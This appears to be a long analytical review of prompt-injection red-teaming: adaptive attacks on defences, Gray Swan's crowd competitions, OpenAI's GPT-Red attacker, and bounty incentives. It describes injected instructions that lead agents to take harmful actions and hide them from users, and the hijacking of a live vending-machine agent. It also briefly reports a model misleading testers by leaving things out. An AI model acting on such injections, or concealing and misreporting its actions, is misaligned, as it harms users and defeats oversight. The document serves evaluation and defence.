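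### Whether unlimited attackers are realistic

A company might reasonably object that no real attacker has unlimited computing power and attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study that gives competing attacks equal numbers of queries, argues similarly that real attackers pay for each query and that repeated suspicious queries may get them caught.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Like cryptanalysts, they assume that the attacker knows the design, and they also allow plenty of computing power. A defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors doesn't meet this standard, which good encryption does. Such a break is a good reason to reject claims that a defence is robust, but it doesn't help a company that already expects some attacks to succeed and wants to know how many.

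The small number of attempts needed greatly weakens this objection. When the search succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, which is few enough for a person to make by hand. The program sometimes had information that a real attacker would lack, such as a filter's confidence score. But even without knowing how MELON worked, the search beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3, compared with 95% with full knowledge.

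*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who revises an injection for six rounds, doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only whether the injection worked. Against PIGuard, this attacker succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The static attack's 0% success rate was therefore too low an estimate for both models. Limiting the attacker's budget can still make a large difference, so the 71% from the stronger search would be too pessimistic for many real attackers.

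The risk of getting caught also depends on where the attacker practises. Anyone can install an open-source defence and attack a private copy without alerting the defender. The winner of LLMail-Inject remarked that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first", and testing this way would work for many commercial products too.

Some defences held up against limited adaptive attackers. Ma and colleagues found that systems which restrict what an agent may do resisted attacks much better than filters did. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent, which checks each action against a set of permissions, reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. In a separate test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded only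 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small test on a weak model with a single attack template.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It makes sense that a fixed rule is harder to manipulate than a model, but such a rule works only where someone can specify in advance what the system must never do or reveal.

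Davies and colleagues' warning about weak automated attacks applies to these tests too. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method of training agents to resist injections and tests it with an attack program that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Although the researchers could have reported this as a near-perfect score, they wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed only that their defence resists static attacks.

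## Gray Swan's competitions across many AI agents

An automated attack can fail because the attack itself is weak, so AI developers also pay crowds of people to attack their models. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, has run public competitions of this kind since September 2024. Participants attack many models in the same scenarios under the same rules, which allows comparisons that a single-target challenge, such as Irarrázaval's, can't provide.

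### The 2025 agent challenge

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models. Gray Swan ran the challenge with UK AISI, which provided funding and reviewed disputed results. Each agent had a simulated job with written rules, and participants tried to make it break them. For example, one agent was a clerk with access to a hundred patients' medical records, and a participant logged in as one patient had to obtain another patient's records. The organisers set 44 tasks and released new ones each week.

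Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attack attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. Participants broke every model on every task. The success rate per attempt ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The best participants' scores are more worrying than those rates. Five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The 22 models and 44 tasks make 968 pairings. If each unique break was a new pairing, these five had each broken 95% of them, and the tie suggests they had run out of pairings to break. As with the winner of LLMail-Inject, the best attackers succeeded almost completely even though the success rate per attempt was low.

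Participants could attack an agent directly in conversation or hide instructions in material it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. These can't be simple shares of all attempts, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, lower than both. Still, the large gap between them suggests that the agents were much worse at resisting hidden instructions than at refusing the person they were talking to. Gray Swan also gave prizes for reporting over-refusals.

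### The 2026 competition on hidden instructions

A later competition dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it worked on computer code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The organisers used four scenarios in a pilot round and left them out of the main results. In each scenario the participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a comment in a file. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the participant's hidden instructions had to make the assistant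 mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

To win, a participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action with no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers set the threshold at 7 based on experience in earlier competitions.

The concealment requirement lowers the headline rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the requirement in about 53% of those cases, giving an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the requirement in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. The headline rates therefore leave out attacks that may still harm the user, such as when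 an agent sends a private file to a stranger and then discloses it.

### What the success rates count

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count every try as an attempt, but only those sent for judging as submissions. After removing exact duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

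The published rates are calculated per attempt, which is sensible for measuring effort. But this method counts rough drafts as failed attacks, misses any success that nobody submitted, and counts a copy of an attack with one character changed as a new attempt.

The organisers gave the models random names, different for each participant, to stop people from choosing targets by reputation. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. But the 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the entrants, accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect their skills.

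Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to trigger. They could see which tools the agent had used so far, but not the tools' full descriptions. Each attack had to work within a single turn, although participants could read the result and start again with a new version.

Most models ran with reasoning switched off, so that models without it would compete on equal terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were exceptions, so the models with the highest and lowest rates ran under different settings. It's hard to say whether reasoning helped or hurt Gemini. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of that model, Anthropic reports mixed results for Claude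 Opus 4.8. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser.

### Why 0.5% is not a real-world failure rate

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. A real attacker would rarely know the user's conversation or the exact name of the tool to trigger in advance, so the researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. They also tested the models without the outer filters that a finished product may have.

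"Upper bound" fairly describes the attacker's access, but not their skill. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over all participants' attempts, including the weakest. When the researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked on some model, the rate against Opus 4.5 was 2.5%. The one-turn limit also excluded attacks that build up over a conversation. A skilled attacker with good information could therefore do better than the published rate, and an ordinary one with poor information would probably do worse.

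The comparisons between models are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 of the main scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability did not predict robustness well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a difficult science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

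The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for an agent. That seems reasonable when the gap between models is large, but a small gap could depend on the mix of scenarios. Attacks on Gemini, for example, succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it used other tools. For someone who wants an agent for one kind of work, the attack success rate for that kind is more useful than the overall rate.

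### Persistence and the compounding formula

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, and Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that more effort always produced more breaks. If participants had been using up a small number of weaknesses, successes would have become rarer as the competition went on.

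Once a participant has an attack that works, small variations on it can produce many more successes, so more successes don't necessarily mean that people kept finding new weaknesses. The researchers found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For several models the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because people had found an effective approach and begun reusing it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes the same problem in other large collections of attacks.

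If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.5%, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average to succeed once, and has a 50% chance of succeeding within about 138.

| Attempts | At 0.5% each (Opus 4.5) | At 8.5% each (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
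| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The table is a useful warning about low rates, but real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Suppose those 24 were unbreakable and participants had spread their attempts evenly across all 37. The average of 0.5% would then come from a rate of about 1.4% in the other 13. An attacker who faced one scenario picked at random would have about a 35% chance of success after 500 attempts, instead of 92%. Further attempts would barely raise it, because success would already be almost certain in the 13 and impossible in the 24.

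Published tests show a similar pattern. Narisetty and colleagues cite attack success rates for Opus 4.5 that rise from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. These rates come from a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 99% after a hundred. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on coding tasks, Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of its attempts succeeded. Shade broke 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard.

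Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because people learn from failed attempts and their later ones may have a better chance than their first. In real use, repeated failures might instead alert the defender and get the attacker blocked, which the formula also ignores. An attacker who already has a good attack can send it to thousands of agents without searching further, and the relevant figure is then that attack's success rate.

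### Repeating an attack and moving it to another model

To test how reliable the winning attacks were, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of them and replayed them on all 13 models, plus two more. Many failed on the model they had originally worked against. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, about the same share as on several of the weaker models.

The failures are to be expected, because a language model's output is partly random, but they make a single trial hard to interpret. Suppose participants try 1,000 attacks that each work 10% of the time and 20 that each work 90% of the time. On average, 118 will succeed, 100 of them from the unreliable group. If participants replay those 118, only about 26 will work again. A rate of 50% or more therefore suggests that a good share of the successful attacks were reliable. The researchers would have preferred to test each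 attack several times, but there were too many for that to be practical.

The replays also showed that attacks that had beaten stronger models tended to transfer better to other models. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, which were in the middle of the range, worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

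Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that beats a well-defended model exploits something basic about how language models follow instructions, whereas simpler attacks work on weaker models but not on stronger ones. That may be right, but much the same pattern would appear if models differed mainly in how strong an attack they can withstand, because an attack that beat the strongest model would usually beat the others too. Participants could also develop an attack on an easy model and then try it on a harder one, so some of the 44 attacks may have beaten other models before they beat Opus 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate the transfer rates. With only 44 attacks, a transfer rate near 44% also has a sampling error of about 15 percentage points either way.

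An attacker who practises on a freely available model will probably learn little that works on the strongest one, but someone who beats the strongest has a good chance against the rest. A company that uses a second model to check the first can't assume that the two will fail on different attacks. In the earlier 2025 challenge, attacks on the more robust models also transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the transfer rates in that challenge at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

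### From winning attacks to system cards

Gray Swan turns the winning attacks into benchmarks, which developers can run on models that were not in the competition. The 2025 challenge produced the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, with 4,700 attacks. In the first run on 19 models, one attack per task broke a model on 20% to 60% of the tasks, and ten attacks per task broke most models on nearly all of them. By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped using ART because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an AI attacker, likewise describes the common robustness tests as saturated.

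A high score on such a benchmark is weaker evidence of robustness than a good result in the competition itself. Participants in the competition adapted their attacks to the models they faced, while the benchmark tests every later model with the same fixed set of attacks. The organisers of the 2026 competition took up to nine winning attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, so more of the attacks came from models that broke more often. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5. A strong new model would therefore face mostly attacks that worked on less robust models, and these rarely work on more robust ones.

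The replacement for ART partly corrects this. It uses 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic published these results in the Opus 5 system card. The last column shows the compounding formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
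| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have added safeguards, so this difference could only have helped the rivals. Anthropic also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks. Nobody designed those attacks against Opus 5, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well it would resist attacks designed against it.

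Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and reports adaptive tests separately in its card. But even in the adaptive coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. Previous cards included results from a live bounty in which people attacked the newest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready.

Reports of the results tend to omit such details. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) repeated the benchmark results and commented that the chart was interesting. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* relied on a different test, Anthropic's own, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic had switched on its strongest safeguards and allowed ten attempts per scenario. Without those safeguards, and with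 reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, even zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure in about 2% of similar scenarios, so "may have solved" is too strong.

Anthropic's figures get this scrutiny partly because the company publishes them. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models. Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, based on known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection results.

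### Sponsors, subjects and training data

The companies whose models Gray Swan tests help fund and design its competitions. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and made suggestions about its design and the paper on it, and an Anthropic model then came first. Meta helped develop the scenarios, OpenAI commented on the paper, and employees of all three companies are among the paper's authors. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest because it sells testing and protection for AI agents.

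The design limits how much this could distort the ranking. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and for most of the harmful actions, code checked whether the action had taken place. UK AISI and CAISI also gave feedback on the scoring. Taking part didn't guarantee a company a good result either. Amazon helped design the scenarios, but 51% of the replayed attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier.

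Sponsors could still influence the results through the choice of scenarios, because a developer may know which situations its training covers well. The researchers suspect that attacks on coding agents succeeded less often (2.51%, compared with 4.82% for tool use) because those scenarios resembled material from the models' safety training. Sponsors can also affect what the public learns. After the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at the companies' request. Attack success rates against these models ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%, but outsiders can't check whether later versions improved.

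The sponsors also receive the attacks. In 2025 the co-sponsoring companies got all of them. In 2026 each company got only the attacks on its own models and on the openly available ones, while UK AISI and CAISI got the full set. According to Dziemian's article, companies can train defences on the attacks they receive, and the attacks they don't receive keep the benchmark useful for later tests.

Giving developers the attacks is right if the aim is to fix weaknesses, but it makes later scores harder to interpret. A model trained on last year's attacks should do better on a benchmark made from them, whether or not it would resist new ones. Withholding some attacks only partly solves this. If one person's template worked on nine models with hardly any changes, the attacks a company receives may include close copies of those Gray Swan has held back. New scenarios are a better safeguard, and the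 organisers plan to add them every quarter.

More attack data doesn't always make a model safer. Zorz reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Defenses can also have side effects. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 4.5 that earlier versions of the model twice misled testers by leaving something out, once by misreporting search results and once by not mentioning a note the model had found. Anthropic thinks its measures against prompt injection were the best explanation. A model trained to ignore suspicious text may also learn not to mention it, even when the user would want to know.

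### The October 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with its largest competition so far, again on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Participants must supervise the agents under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. It also watches for agents that break out of the simulated environment.

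Kahn interviewed the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, about how the work had changed. In the first competition, in September 2024, participants broke the weakest chatbots within minutes, and clever ones could usually break even the best within about a day. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The targets are now agents, and setting up an attack takes much more technical skill. Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The online community still has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it going. The new platform offers challenges for beginners, training certificates and a route into professional testing.

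A smaller pool of capable attackers would make future results harder to interpret. If success rates fall from one competition to the next, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have left. Gray Swan could help separate these explanations by including the same old model in every competition. If the success rate against that model also fell, weaker attackers would be a likely reason.

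Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes results from a challenge held after the relaunch, from 16 to 27 November. Across its 24 models, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That is close to the range from the competition published in March, but the models and tasks were different, so the similarity doesn't show that agent security has failed to improve.

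## An AI attacker on a test first given to people

In Gray Swan's competitions, the same crowd attacks many models. In July 2026 OpenAI did nearly the reverse, changing the attacker while keeping the model and the tasks the same. It replicated Gray Swan's 2025 test of hidden instructions and had GPT-Red, an internal model trained to find prompt injections, attack GPT-5.1 in it. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The company also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, and reported that the flagship version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

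### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a set of defender models practise against each other and all improve. According to OpenAI's preprint, a program starts each round by picking a task and a defender, then gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, such as a single search result or file. GPT-Red can try out drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

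In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders, so that it had to look for each one's weaknesses. The final training run used roughly as much computing power as the same stage of training for one of OpenAI's commercial models.

### What the 84% and the 13% measure

The comparison is close to a controlled experiment. People and GPT-Red both attacked GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and harmful goals were fixed in advance. GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios, and apparently had not trained against GPT-5.1 either, since OpenAI lists models up to GPT-5.2 as held out of its training. It had, however, practised on later models from the same family. If everything else was equal, the gap in results would measure the difference between the attackers.

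The human and GPT-Red results may not be directly comparable. The human attacks came from the original competition and GPT-Red's came from OpenAI's internal copy, so any difference in the software or grading would affect the result. People attacked GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, and their attacks had to succeed while staying hidden from the user. GPT-Red faced a different test if OpenAI's copy used other settings or didn't require the attacks to be hidden.

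GPT-Red could also learn more from its failures than the competition's participants, who read the agent's response and tried again. Its tool for testing drafts could return the defender's full record of actions, a grader's feedback and the probability the defender gave to each word fragment. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding, which a person reading the reply might not notice.

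The biggest doubt is about what the 13% measures. The announcement presents it as a share of scenarios, but it can't be the share that human participants broke in the original competition. Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of any model, at 35%, so participants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios where they could attack it. They did so even though the organisers added GPT-5.1 partway through and it received fewer attempts than any other model. The 13% can't be the success rate per attempt either, because no model's rate exceeded 8.5%.

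The 13% is more likely to be an average over individual human attacks. The preprint describes removing the human-written attack from each saved example and having an AI write a new one, and it calls the results average attack success rates. The 13% may therefore be the rate at which saved human attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1. It could also be the success rate of attacks submitted for judging, which was 12.8% across all models. Either way, the comparison would be between a typical human attack, perhaps written for another model, and one that GPT-Red had refined on GPT-5.1.

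One of OpenAI's other results fits this reading. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no chance to test its attack on the target, roughly matched the human figure. That would be surprising if the figure represented people who had studied the target's replies and kept trying.

So the fairer comparison is probably GPT-Red's 84% against something above 35% for the crowd as a whole. GPT-Red would still be ahead, and it is a single system that OpenAI can run at any time, whereas the crowd needed a prize fund and several weeks. The number of attempts also matters, but the announcement doesn't give it for either side. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

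### What has changed since 2025

In older research, people generally did better than automated attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. People also beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

Part of the reversal since then may come from how researchers counted, because each method helped the side that won. The 2025 comparison set a crowd's best result against a single run of the program, whereas OpenAI's gave the machine repeated tries and probably used an average for the human side.

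Earlier results from Crucible, an online platform where people attack language models, had instead favored automated attacks. There, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only 5.2% of users, or about 87 people, automated anything. These users chose to automate, and people who can write an attack program are probably better attackers to begin with. They may also have saved automation for challenges that suited it. The gap of 22 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much an average user would gain by automating.

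In Crucible, automation did best on challenges that required trying many possibilities in order. On some challenges that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand often did so about five times faster. Even with automation, a person had to decide what the program should try.

GPT-Red both comes up with attack ideas and does the repetitive searching. OpenAI's tests suggest that both abilities help. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, untrained GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding new successful attacks. OpenAI ran each attacker only three times, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

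OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier AI attacker that targeted the company's browser agent and found strategies that did not appear in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, so its success is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do.

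GPT-Red has also beaten a system in actual use. Andon Labs had supplied OpenAI's office with a vending machine run by an AI agent, which set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. No one reported giving people the same task, and few attackers would have such a good simulation, but the attack did carry over from practice to a very small working business.

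The Decoder's headline for *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* described the approach as "working better than humans ever did". OpenAI is more careful in a footnote to the preprint, which says that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack it has not explored. In GPT-Red's main tests, someone had already chosen the harmful goal and where to place the attack. Human attackers often have to work these out themselves, for example by noticing that an agent reads a neglected field in a calendar invitation or has access to something worth stealing. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, conversations of several turns and jailbreaks. People probably keep an advantage in deciding where to look, but they are losing it in refining an attack once they know.

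Outsiders can't check much of this or rerun the test that produced the 84% figure, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. That is a reasonable precaution with a model built to hijack other models.

### Resistance to the attacker used in training

The 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol covers direct injections, in which the user writes a message to try to override the developer's instructions. For example, a developer might tell a model never to reveal a PIN, and the user tries to get it. Sol's failure rate against indirect injections, the kind in Gray Swan's test, was about 75 times as high, at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

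It is tempting to set that 3.77% beside the 84% for GPT-5.1 and conclude that attacks became over twenty times less successful. But the 84% is a share of scenarios. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the newer rates divide successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender, so every failed draft lowers them. Suppose GPT-Red made 20 independent queries in each scenario, each with a 3.77% chance of success. It would still break

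1 − (1 − 0.0377)^20 ≈ 54%

of the scenarios. The figure of 20 is invented, but it shows how a low rate per query can coexist with a high rate per scenario.

The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks it produced. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts during a test, but it had never trained against GPT-5.6. The defender therefore moved second, whereas Nasr and colleagues had argued that a fair test lets the attacker do so.

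GPT-5.6's low failure rate in these conditions may mean that it learned to ignore instructions from people who have no authority to give them, which would protect it against every attacker. Or it may have learned to recognize GPT-Red's attacks, a defense that could fail if the attacker changed its approach. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were also generally better at breaking every version of the defender. A GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

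OpenAI ran several tests to tell the two explanations apart. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out some sets of tasks and the whole field of agentic coding. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every group and 89% in the best one. Its resistance rose during training, so it had clearly learned something beyond the examples it saw. But it still failed against 11% to nearly 50% of the attacks, depending on the group. That is far above 0.05%, even allowing for OpenAI's warning that grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The held-out attacks also came from the same attacker as the training attacks.

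Jailbreaks test whether training on injections also helps against a less similar kind of attack. OpenAI reports in Sol's system card that the model resisted multi-turn jailbreaks from internal red-teaming exercises about as well as recent models had. OpenAI was still revising that test and calls the results directional, but they give no sign that the training helped much.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every saved human attack from the 2025 competition except one, which OpenAI says the grader wrongly marked as a success. Those attacks were several months old, and Gray Swan had given OpenAI the ones aimed at its models. Newer human attacks were a harder test.

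### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 and its successors

Sol did hardly any better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on Gray Swan's newer set of human attacks, which Anthropic used for its Opus 5 card. According to the extract on Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol. OpenAI had reported a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, compared with its best model of four months earlier. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of injection, but a customer who runs agents would care more about Gray Swan's.

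The smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, differ even more between the two tests.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per query | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns use different units, so only the order within each can be compared, and the order is reversed. Luna looks slightly safer than the others against GPT-Red but is easily the weakest against human attackers. The differences in the GPT-Red column are small and may be chance. Even so, someone choosing a model from that column could not have known that Luna was more than twice as easy to hijack as Sol when people attacked it.

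OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of graphics processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, the system card reports that government testers at UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. A very large search by the developer can therefore miss what another team finds quickly. This isn't clearly a case of people outperforming machines, because UK AISI builds its own automated attacks and may have used them. OpenAI says it fixed the attacks reported before release.

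The next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on both kinds of test, but more against GPT-Red. Its failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, OpenAI reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. (Sol's rate differs from the 20.0% above because the attacks were different.) OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, which may account for some of the gain. A threefold improvement against other people's attacks is still substantial, and it is a better guide to what a new attacker would face than the larger drop against GPT-Red.

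OpenAI also took half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data, which made the tests less dependent on the attackers used in training. The company reports high refusal rates.

GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% in Gray Swan's November challenge is the most encouraging outside result, because the attacks were new, unlike those in a saved benchmark. But by then OpenAI had changed much more than its use of GPT-Red, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from training against an AI attacker.

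## What prizes and rules lead attackers and defenders to do

Every result so far depended on who chose to attack and how long they kept trying, and prizes and rules affect both. They also affect the organiser, who often writes the rules and usually hopes the system will withstand the attacks.

### Whether it pays to enter

Let *P* be the prize in a challenge, *q* a person's chance of winning it, *T* the hours the attempt will take, and *w* what the person could earn per hour elsewhere. For someone who cares only about money, entering makes sense if

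*q* × *P* > *w* × *T*.

Enjoyment, reputation or a result worth publishing can make up for a shortfall in prize money. Anyone who finds a working attack must then decide whether to report it or keep it to use, sell, or save for a contest with a bigger prize. For a purely selfish attacker, reporting makes sense only if the reward is worth more than the best of these alternatives.

Schneier argued in 1998 that most prizes were too small to pay for serious work. Jeremy Bowers, a developer who liked finding security holes, wrote in a comment on Schneier's *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005) that no contest had ever seemed worth entering, because it was too hard to predict what an entrant would find and whether the company would pay for it. Bowers thought that a company offering a prize big enough to attract skilled people could hire them for less.

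The sums paid in AI challenges suggest that Bowers was right about the money. Anthropic's public demo paid about $15 per hour of effort. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, the 3,700 hours spent on it would have cost $462,500. Gray Swan's $40,000 for the 2026 competition on hidden instructions comes to about $86 for each of the 464 entrants, or less than $5 per successful attack.

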